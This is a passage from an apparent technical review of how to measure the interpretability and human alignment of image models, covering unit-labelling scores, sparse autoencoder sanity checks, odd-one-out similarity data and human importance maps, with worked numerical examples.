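3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and keep the pixels that reach this value. These pixels are the unit's region.
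4. For each concept, count the pixels that the unit's region shares with the concept, and divide by the number of pixels in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and the counts run over all the relevant images.
5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's region has 400 pixels, the concept "wheel" covers 500, and they share 100. The IoU is 100 / (400 + 500 − 100) = 0.125. This is three times the acceptance threshold, although three quarters of the unit's region lies outside the wheels. With the same two areas, an overlap of 35 pixels would still meet the threshold (35 / 865 = 0.0405), although more than nine tenths of the region would lie outside the wheels.

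The threshold is stricter than it seems from these figures. A unit's region always covers about 0.5% of the pixels in the collection, so if a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the whole region lies inside the concept. If a concept covers 1% and the unit is unrelated to it, the expected IoU is about 0.003, less than a tenth of the threshold. But the method takes the best match from 1,197 concepts, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

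Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that other values change how many units count as detectors but leave the networks' ranking stable. That justifies using the count to compare networks, but not calling a particular unit a wheel detector when its IoU is 0.05.

Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a label described most of the patches. The units came from an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, and the comparison included only units that raters had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Like the plausibility measure for written descriptions, this check covers only images that activate a unit strongly.

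The first layer scores poorly because Broden's vocabulary of colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there. In the fourth layer, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". A low score can therefore mean either that the unit is unclear or that nobody has labelled what it responds to. The method could find a watermark unit only if someone had already outlined the watermarks.

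Later methods need less labelling. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images and compares a unit with any list of concepts the user supplies, while MILAN searches for an open-ended description. A user of CLIP-Dissect still has to think of the right concept.

### Similarity among a unit's strongest images

Similarity scores, which require no vocabulary, are based on the assumption that people can recognise a unit if the images that activate it look alike. The Interpretability Index of Klindt and colleagues is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a unit most strongly. They measured similarity in several ways, mainly with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network.

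"Perspicuity in Deep Learning Models of Images" checks LPIPS against people by automating the forced-choice test. A program chose whichever query image was more similar to one of the nine strong references, and the paper compares its choices with those of human participants. Agreement reached an AUC of 0.71 in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 and was weaker in later ones, so the rest of the analysis uses only an early layer. This agreement is modest and concerns the choices in the test rather than the index itself.

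A vague unit and a polysemantic one can also have the same average similarity. Suppose a unit's six strongest images show three cats and three cars. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, the average over the 15 pairs is 0.38. A unit whose six images all loosely resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.38 for every pair, gets the same score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures clarity, meaning how easily people can see a common theme, separately from polysemanticity. It also describes user studies that compare such measures with people's perception.

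### The Machine Interpretability Score

The 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues automates the forced-choice test more fully. It measures similarity with DreamSim, a combination of image models fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. Let q₊ and q₋ be the strongly and weakly activating query images, E₊ and E₋ the two sets of references, and s the average similarity between a query and a set. The evidence for the correct choice is

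D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)],

and the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/0.16)).

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries. The paper's formula multiplies D by 0.16, but the reported scores fit division by 0.16. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so D can't exceed 4, and multiplication would limit the score to about 0.65, whereas the reported scores reach 0.99.

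For example, suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weak query has similarities of 0.30 and 0.35, respectively. Then D = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and p = 0.83.

The constant is the only number fitted to human data, and the researchers chose it using 5% of the units that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested with people in 2023. Across all the tested units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a score that predicted people's true accuracy perfectly would not have reached a correlation of 1, because only about 30 people judged each unit. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured accuracy of 30 people has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. The researchers estimated that this noise limits the correlation to 0.82. When the score and human accuracy were each averaged over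 a network's units, the correlation across networks was 0.98.

They then tested the score's predictions in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. They selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people took the forced-choice test on them. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, with random units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

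This is the best-validated automatic score for image models, but it predicts accuracy in the forced-choice test and shares that test's weaknesses. In the example, a fifth of D comes from the weak references, so elimination raises the score, just as it raises accuracy in the human test. The score also normally uses only the most extreme query images.

Simple features can score very well. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. During training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined. The researchers suggest that networks first learn colours and simple shapes, then replace them with more complex features that are harder to recognise. The score could therefore fall while the network learns features that matter more to people.

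The score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This comparison has much more statistical power than the human tests on nine and on six models, which found no significant relationship. But it assumes the score works equally well for hundreds of models where nobody has tested it with people.

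Wider layers also scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, although they may also differ in depth and other properties. An exploratory comparison of original layers with two kinds of SAE showed no systematic difference. In a vision transformer, however, blinded raters had judged SAE units clearer than neurons, so the advantage of SAEs may depend on the network or on how researchers measure clarity.

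### The monosemanticity score

SAE researchers often use another similarity score, the monosemanticity score of Pach and others (2026), which weights every pair of images by how strongly both activate the unit. Chiaburu and colleagues give it as

MS = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ aᵢ aⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of images, aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j. The sum runs over all pairs of different images, counting each pair in both orders. A separate image model supplies the similarities, so that the model under study doesn't grade itself.

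In this form, the score depends heavily on how often a unit is active. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one unit is fully active on five very similar ones (S = 0.9) and inactive on the rest. Its score is 20 × 0.9 / 9,900, or 0.0018. Another unit is fully active on 99 assorted images with an average similarity of 0.2 and inactive on the remaining one, so it scores about 0.196. The second unit scores over 100 times higher, though only the first has a recognisable theme. Dividing by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ instead of n(n − 1) would give scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

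The results of Chiaburu and colleagues are consistent with this. For all nine pairings of an image model with a dataset, the basic SAEs, which have the most active units, had the highest average scores, followed by the TopK SAEs and then the matching-pursuit SAEs, which have by far the fewest active units. This ranking may have little to do with how clear the units are.

### Explaining a unit and predicting its responses

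Explain-and-predict scores use a language model in place of the person who describes a unit and tries to predict its activity. Researchers developed the approach for language models, where it is called the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps.

1. Train an SAE on patch activations.
2. Cut each image into a four-by-four grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each cell.
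3. Take the ten images that activate a unit most. For five of them, give a language model the captions and activations of all the cells, and ask what the cells with high activations have in common.
4. Give the language model its own explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The average over the tested units is the SAE's score.

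An explanation scores well only if it is right about which parts of the images activate the unit, so "bird" scores low if the unit responds only to the branch under the bird. An incomplete explanation can still score well. In a published example, the language model's explanation that a unit responds to green vegetation scored 0.76, although the cells the model was given included blue sky with an activation of 6 as well as a grassy field with an activation of 5.

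To compare the score with people, the researchers showed participants five images for each of two units. Participants described each unit, then rated its activation in the cells of ten more images for each. Sixteen participants remained after exclusions. For each image, the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual activations, once for the language model and once for people. Across 14 images, the two sets of results correlated at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.866. The researchers analysed the other six images separately because the unit was inactive throughout each one.

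The researchers also hand-picked the two units, which responded to branches and to water, and most people could name both. The survey therefore tests whether the same *images* are difficult for people and for the language model. It can't show whether the score ranks *units* as people would, which is what researchers use it for. The researchers excluded participants whose descriptions of both units were missing or very vague, though a test of recognisability should count such failures. The language model did better than the average participant on both units (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so its score is not an estimate of how well people would do.

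A control experiment gives firmer evidence that the predictions depend on what the captions describe. When the researchers shuffled the captions among the cells, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.354 to −0.014. The control doesn't show that the units were learned, because shuffling the captions would also remove the score of a random direction that responds to green.

Captioning also loses information. A fixed grid can cut a wheel into four pieces that the captioner doesn't recognise, and the captions may leave out a curve's angle or a faint pattern. Most of the terms in the explanations were generic. A low score can therefore reflect an unclear unit, a poor caption or a weak language model. The average score for the same SAE ranged from 0.20 with the smallest language model to 0.35 with one of the larger ones, so scores are comparable only when they use the same captioner and language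 model.

### Whether the scores agree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated seven measures for their 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. Two of them, the monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores, are meant to measure clarity directly. The other five describe the reconstruction and the dictionary, including how many units are active, how much the directions overlap and how far they are from real activations. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and only one of those pairs was related in the way the researchers expected. The two clarity scores were not strongly correlated with each other or with any of the other measures.

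The two scores also led to opposite conclusions about whether SAEs help. In the last layer of a DINO model applied to bird photographs, the original neurons had a higher monosemanticity score than the SAE units (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower autointerpretability score (0.276 against 0.349).

This is good evidence against replacing one score with another, but weaker evidence that clarity has many independent aspects. The monosemanticity score partly measures how often units are active. The researchers also used a different image model to compute its similarities for each model they studied, so its values may not be comparable across those models. And the correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether units within one SAE that are clear by one score would also be clear by another.

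### Random baselines

A high score could also come from the scoring method, just as a convincing picture can come from the display method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some of their parts held at or near random values. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions, and another fixes the encoder's. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline lets each decoder direction move slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more.

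On activations from language models, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on a test of whether single units match known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing the model's answers. A high score on any of these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

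Training does make a difference. The soft-frozen SAE has a trained encoder, so training can change when its units respond, even though their decoder directions hardly move. With the *encoder* frozen, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test and in 20 of 30 on editing, although the gaps were often small.

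Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. If this also happens with images, an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still have no unit for a rare feature that people consider important, such as an unusual sign of disease.

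There is much less evidence for image models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with untrained copies only by looking at the images that activated their units. Some trained units in two of the four layers looked clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The comparison has no numerical score, so it can't show whether the near-ties found on language models also occur on image models. Those near-ties are a reason to run the same baselines on image models.

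### Tests against annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran such a control on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They take attributes that people have labelled, such as a striped belly on a bird, and look for units that are active on the same images. They measure the match by F₁, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts images with both the attribute and an active unit, FP those with only an active unit, and FN those with only the attribute.

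An SAE may split one concept across several units, so the method can combine them. It picks the best-matching unit, then keeps adding the unit that best matches the images still unexplained, until F₁ stops improving. The combination counts as active if any of its units is.

Suppose 40 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One unit is active on 20 of these and no others, for an F₁ of 0.67. A second unit is active on 16 of the remaining striped birds and four plain ones. Together they are active on 36 striped birds and four plain ones, which raises F₁ to 0.90. But a unit active on all 100 birds would score 0.57, so the raw figure is misleading. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, obtained with the same procedure. If that score were 0.57, the adjusted score would be 0.33.

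Combining units with "or" works if one unit responds to small striped birds and another to large ones. It doesn't work for the paper's example, in which one unit responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the combination would also be active for a plain belly or a striped wing. Detecting a striped belly would require both units to be active.

A match may also reflect a correlated feature, such as the habitat of striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute or object. If a solid belly becomes striped, the units matched to "striped" should become active and those matched to "solid" should become inactive. Their TAPAScore measures how consistently this happens. It is a stronger test than matching if the synthetic change leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

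Of the measures Klotz and colleagues compared, only their matching score and TAPAScore reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They also found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but could respond less consistently to the controlled changes, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Like Network Dissection, neither score can assess features missing from the annotations.

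### Choosing and calibrating a score

The direction of the search matters for perspicuity because people may recognise what a unit detects without considering it salient. A unit that detects watermarks, for example, could do very well on scores that start from a unit and test whether people would recognise it. Scores that start from labelled concepts can show whether a feature people care about has a unit.

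| Question | Suitable score | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does a labelled feature have a unit that responds in the same place? | Network Dissection | Features nobody has labelled |
| Does an SAE contain units for a list of attributes? | Matching score, minus that of an untrained SAE | Correlated features |
| Do those units follow the attribute when it changes alone? | TAPAScore | Attributes without controlled image pairs |
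| Would people do well on the unit in a forced-choice test? | Machine Interpretability Score | Milder activations and the name of the feature |
| Can a description predict where the unit responds? | Autointerpretability score | Features that captions leave out |

None of these scores has a value that means "recognisable" for every model, so researchers need to calibrate the score on units that have been tested with people. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 units, and 3,000 score above a cut-off. The researchers draw 50 units at random from above the cut-off and 50 from below, and test whether people can recognise them, using a task that prevents elimination. People recognise 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The estimated number of recognisable units is then 3,000 × 0.8 + 7,000 × 0.2 = 3,800. Counting every unit above the cut-off would give 3,000, including about 600 that people can't recognise,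 and would miss about 1,400 that they can.

The sample should include every layer the researchers want to describe, because the agreement between LPIPS and people varied from layer to layer. It should also include random directions or units from an untrained network, the same controls a display needs. If the researchers use the sample to set a cut-off or a constant, they need to check it on human-tested units outside the sample.

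A calibration also applies only to units like those in the sample. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to train networks to be more interpretable by optimising a version of their score. A network trained this way could score well on DreamSim without becoming clearer to people, so its units would need a new human test.

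## Comparing the model's similarity structure with human judgements

Tests of single units don't show how a representation arranges images relative to one another. A model may place a photograph of a fox close to one of a cat, as most people would, or close to one of a starfish because the backgrounds match. Researchers study this by comparing how models and people group images. They also compare the image regions a model relies on with those people consider important. Both comparisons can be made without first choosing units.

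### The odd-one-out task

Participants see three images and choose the one that doesn't belong, which also identifies the pair they consider most alike. To get a model's answer, researchers calculate the similarity s of each pair of representations, often as a dot product (multiply matching activations and add up the results). The probability that image k is the odd one out is then

P(k) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

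Suppose a model has one neuron for wheels and one for fur. Image i shows a dog in a cart (2, 1), image j a bicycle (1, 0) and image k a cat (0, 1). The similarities are 2 for the cart and the bicycle, 1 for the cart and the cat, and 0 for the bicycle and the cat. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the cat is the odd one out with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The probability is 0.24 for the bicycle and 0.09 for the cart. People who care more about animals than wheels would choose the bicycle as the odd one out.

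Researchers often divide the similarities by a number T, called the temperature, before taking the exponentials. At T = 0.5 the cat's probability is 0.87, and at T = 2 it is 0.51. Lowering T makes the choices more consistent without changing which one is most likely.

### Coarse and fine judgements

The main source of human answers is THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 objects with about 4.7 million odd-one-out responses. Most triplets were shown to only one person, so to measure how far people agree, the THINGS researchers showed each of 1,000 triplets to 30 participants. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports that a participant's answer matched the most common answer of the others 67.8% of the time. A model that scores 60% is therefore much closer to the practical limit than to the 33% expected from guessing.

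THINGS draws its triplets at random, so it mostly tests coarse judgements about broad kinds of objects. If one object in ten were an animal, only one triplet in 1,000 would show three animals. Fine judgements, such as which of three dogs is the odd one out, would be rarer still.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) introduced Levels, a more balanced set of judgements from 473 people. It has coarse triplets, fine triplets and a third type that tests whether people and models separate one category from another. Models did worst on the coarse triplets. A supervised vision transformer, ViT-B, agreed with people on 36.1% of them, barely more than guessing, and the best model, DINOv2, agreed on 57.4%.

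### Similar choices from different properties

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all pairs of images. Researchers make one table of similarities for people and one for the model, then correlate the entries. For the 1,854 THINGS objects, each table has 1,717,731 distinct pairs. In a small example, people rank buffalo and spider as the most similar pair, then buffalo and grass, then spider and grass. A model that relies on background ranks buffalo and grass first, spider and grass second, and buffalo and spider last, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking.

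A single correlation doesn't show which properties produced it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for these properties by using the activations of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices. They then fitted a short list of non-negative numbers to each object so that the lists predicted the choices, and did the same for the human responses. Each list had 70 numbers, or dimensions, for the network and 68 for people.

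Two experts who didn't know where each dimension came from judged whether it was visual (such as round or green), semantic (such as food-related), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. The researchers found the same visual bias in four other networks, including CLIP. The experts agreed on 82% of these judgements, though they worked in the researchers' laboratory.

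The similarity tables for people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even close matches could differ in meaning. For example, the network's counterpart to the human animal dimension was also high for cages and mesh, and low for some animals. Heatmaps and synthetic images had seemed to confirm the interpretations of the network's dimensions, and only the direct comparison with people revealed these differences. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice using very different dimensions.

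The human result also affects what "salient" means here, because recognising that bread and soup are both food takes knowledge about the objects, which may have no visual feature in common. A model could have units that detect crusts and bowls perfectly, and its similarity structure could still give a different odd one out from the one people choose.

### Training models on human similarity judgements

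Muttenthaler and colleagues, who published a version of their work in *Nature* in November 2025, also tried to correct the mismatch. In an accompanying article, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat because of properties such as background colour and texture. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, models capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, much better than relations between broad categories. In one network, for example, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits.

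THINGS has too few images to retrain a large model directly. Lampinen and Greff report that models trained on it soon overfit and lose earlier skills. The researchers therefore trained the models in three steps.

1. They froze a large SigLIP model and trained a small adapter on its output, x′ = Wx + b, to predict the THINGS responses. A penalty kept W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would scale all the activations equally. The adapter therefore changed the original arrangement only where the human data gave it enough reason to. The adapted model is the teacher.
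2. They grouped ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's representations. From these they built triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible answer. The result, AligNet, contains millions of simulated judgements.
3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. All the student's weights could change, but a penalty kept them near their original values.

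For one triplet, the student's loss is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A student that gives the same values has a loss of 0, one that gives each answer a third has a loss of 0.27, and one that swaps the first and last values has a loss of 1.15. So the student also learns how divided the answers should be, which the teacher had learned from estimates of human uncertainty.

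The table shows how often models agreed with the most common human answer on Levels, as a percentage.

| | Coarse | Fine | Category boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person compared with the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| Lowest original model | 36.1 | 46.0 | 70.4 |
| Highest original model | 57.4 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| Models after training | 65.7 to 68.6 | 58.9 to 62.9 | up to 93.2 |

Training helped most with coarse judgements. It also raised the weaker models' scores on fine judgements, but the highest score on those did not change.

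The trained models' coarse scores are higher than the human figure, but this doesn't mean their judgements are more humanlike than people's. If four of five people choose the starfish and one chooses the cat, a model that chooses the starfish scores 100%, while the people average 80% because one of them disagrees with the rest.

The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. On ten sets of images, classification from a single labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of these gains could come from the large, capable teacher rather than the human data, so the fairest comparison is with a student whose teacher had no adapter. On triplets where an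 aligned and an unaligned model gave different answers, every participant's choices matched the aligned model's more often.

Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity depends on context and may vary between people and cultures, and that human judgements contain mistakes a technical system shouldn't copy. The student models were also trained on judgements simulated by the teacher model, so they can reproduce its errors about how people judge similarity.

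### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

The adapter is an example of a flexible comparison, in which researchers first transform a model's representation to fit human data and then test how well it predicts new judgements. This usually improves the predictions a lot, but it can hide differences between models. Suppose one model stores shape s and texture t as (s, 3t), and another stores them as (3s, t). Texture dominates similarity in the first model and shape in the second. If people weigh them equally, the fit divides the first model's texture number and the second model's shape number by 3. Both models then have the representation (s, t) and make identical predictions.

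Avitan and Golan tested how often this leads researchers to the wrong model. They created artificial experiments in which they knew the right model, because nobody knows it in a real experiment.

1. They fitted a linear transformation for each of 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgements, and set the temperature so that simulated answers varied as much as people's.
2. They chose one fitted network and drew simulated human answers from its probabilities.
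3. They fitted all 20 original networks to those answers from scratch, including the one that had produced them.
4. They tested the fitted networks on new images and checked whether the network behind the answers predicted them best.

They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size, 30 times per network. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. With a few thousand training triplets, the procedure succeeded in fewer than 20% of cases, and with 100,000 in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, its success rate stayed below 80%. Adding ten more candidate networks lowered that to about 70%.

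The errors were systematic. One network, a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, often fit the answers best even when another network had produced them. Networks whose arrangement had changed most when they were originally fitted to people's judgements were especially hard to identify from their own answers. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions didn't help, so the number of adjustable weights did not explain the problem.

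Less flexible comparisons identified the right network more often but predicted human judgements less well. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, since more random triplets add little. Their percentages apply only to one task and one set of candidate models. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because none of the candidates is the human visual system.

A flexible fit mainly tests what a representation *encodes*. The AligNet teacher's success on THINGS (61.7%) means that SigLIP's activations contain enough information to imitate people's groupings after a linear transformation, but not that the original SigLIP groups images that way. To test that, researchers have to compare the original model's similarities with people's without fitting anything.

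### How people mark important regions

A model can also agree with people about which objects are similar while relying on different parts of the picture than people do. Researchers can check for this with human importance maps. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from two online games. In both, one player marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. A partner sees the marked parts on a blank canvas and tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Each pixel's value in the finished map is the share of players who marked it.

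The player's partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a VGG-16 network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. Using a network made the larger collection possible, but players might learn to mark what helps the network. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. Players tended to mark animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. These maps record what people choose to point out, which may differ from where they look first.

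The researchers made each model's map from the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. They divided the rank correlation between the human and model maps by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best of 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored 38%, or a raw correlation of about 0.25.

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a map of important regions can match people's maps without reflecting anything about the particular image. Fel and colleagues used the average ClickMe map as a baseline, and only 42 of the 84 networks did better. Eye-tracking studies have the same problem. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its models predicted people's gaze better than a central bias alone, but by less than the raw scores suggested.

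### Training on importance maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the human maps, using a method they call the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. For each training photograph with a ClickMe map, the penalty compares the human map with the network's gradient map at several levels of detail. Before comparing them, the method rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and sets negative values to 0.

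For example, a human map of four pixels, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1.73, 0, 0, 0). A model map of (8, 0, 0, 0) also becomes (1.73, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty is zero even though the model's gradients are twice as large as the values in the human map. A model map of (0, 0, 0, 8) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73), which is at a distance of 2.45 from the human map. The penalty therefore depends on where the most important pixels are, not on the overall strength of the gradients.

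Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and also improved its ImageNet accuracy. A large rise was expected, because training and testing used the same game and the same kind of gradient map. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. The pictures revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players considered important. The harmonised transformer's curve of accuracy against visible pixels was much closer to the human curve than the ordinary transformer's was, although it had not been trained to match that curve.

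Still, the penalty applies to locations, so a network that relies on the texture of a dog's face could satisfy it just as well as one that relies on the eyes and nose.

### Whether more capable models are less like people

Among the 84 networks, those more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to match human importance maps less well as their accuracy increased. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but scored only 22% for agreement with people, no more than a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues found similar trade-offs with Clicktionary and the animal experiment.

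Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extend this argument to several hundred models and to the brain. They compared models with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. Among the weaker models, more accurate ones predicted the recordings better. In one dataset of recordings, this relationship reversed above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 model that exceeded human accuracy on ImageNet, matched the recordings no better than a small network from 2019. A ResNet-50 trained to resist malicious changes to images agreed most closely with human importance maps, and agreement fell among more accurate models.

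Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models now exploit cues such as background textures and overall image statistics, which people use less. The team doesn't regard the decline as unavoidable, because harmonised networks did better on the brain recordings too. They call for different training data and objectives, as one reply to Bowers and colleagues had.

In other large comparisons, however, more accurate models tended to match the brain better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) tested 594 vision models and found a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and how well they matched brain recordings. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found a similar tendency with ImageNet performance and human brain scans. These results don't directly refute a decline in alignment among the most accurate models, because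 the correlation across all models can be positive even with such a decline. For example, if five models in order of increasing accuracy have alignment scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, the correlation between accuracy rank and alignment is still 0.83. The 2025 study describes a logarithmic relationship, in which gains shrink as accuracy rises, and this fits a plateau better than a decline.

The measures may also capture different things. Linsley and colleagues themselves cite evidence that more accurate models make decisions, and even mistakes, more like people's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites earlier work in which neither larger models nor different architectures significantly improved agreement with human similarity judgements. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that models could become better at predicting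 neural responses while moving further from how the brain works, so even a high and rising score may not establish that a model works like the brain.

The evidence from importance maps has its own weakness because it depends on gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Plain gradient maps also did poorly when Binder and colleagues checked them by blurring image regions. If newer models have noisier gradients, their measured agreement with people could fall without any change in which parts of the image they use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, which also uses ClickMe, avoids taking gradients through part of its model because that part would dominate the map. Repeating the comparison with maps made by covering image regions would test whether the decline depends on the type of map.

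There is therefore some evidence that more capable models rely on less human-like image regions, but whether their vision is less human-like overall depends on the measure. The best recent models also do nearly as well as people on visual anagrams, which require combining distant parts of an image.

### Matching similarities with unrecognisable units

Agreement on similarity doesn't require recognisable units. A rotation turns all the points in a space together, so it changes every neuron's activation but leaves all distances and angles the same. If R is the rotation matrix, RᵀR is the identity matrix, and the dot product of two rotated representations is

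(Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y.

The table shows the effect of one such rotation on the dog in the cart, the bicycle and the cat. The new first neuron is 0.6 × wheels + 0.8 × fur, and the new second neuron is −0.8 × wheels + 0.6 × fur.

| Image | Original neurons (wheels, fur) | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a cart | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Bicycle | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Cat | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

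After the rotation, the similarities are still 2, 1 and 0. For the cart and the bicycle, the rotated neurons give 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2. The cat is still the odd one out with probability 0.67, and any RSA score is unchanged. But the first neuron now responds to all three pictures, and more strongly to the cat than to the bicycle, so nobody would recognise it as a unit for wheels or for fur. The two codes for cats and elephant skin at the start also have the same similarities but differ in what each neuron responds to, as do AlexNet's channels before and after Bau and colleagues rotated them.

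Conversely, a model can have recognisable units but group images differently from people. Tripling the fur neuron's values, for example, changes the representations of the three images to (2, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 3). Each neuron still responds to one visual feature, but the cart and the cat now have a similarity of 9, and the bicycle becomes the odd one out.

The part of the AligNet loss that comes from human judgements depends only on similarities, so it is the same for clear neurons and for any rotation of them. Colin and colleagues suggest that training on odd-one-out judgements could make units more recognisable, since coarse alignment and recognisability were correlated across their six models. They may be right, but the loss doesn't directly reward recognisable units, so researchers would have to test the trained units with people.

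The rotation argument is weaker for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than for neurons. If the activations are rotated, rotating the SAE's directions in the same way gives exactly the same code, reconstruction error and penalty. So if two representations had identical dot products for every pair of images, one would be a rotation of the other, and the same SAE units would be available in both. Real comparisons between models and people are far from that exact match. A correlation of 0.55 is compatible with very different directions, as with the animal dimension that also responded to cages, and an odd-one-out answer records only which pair is closest.
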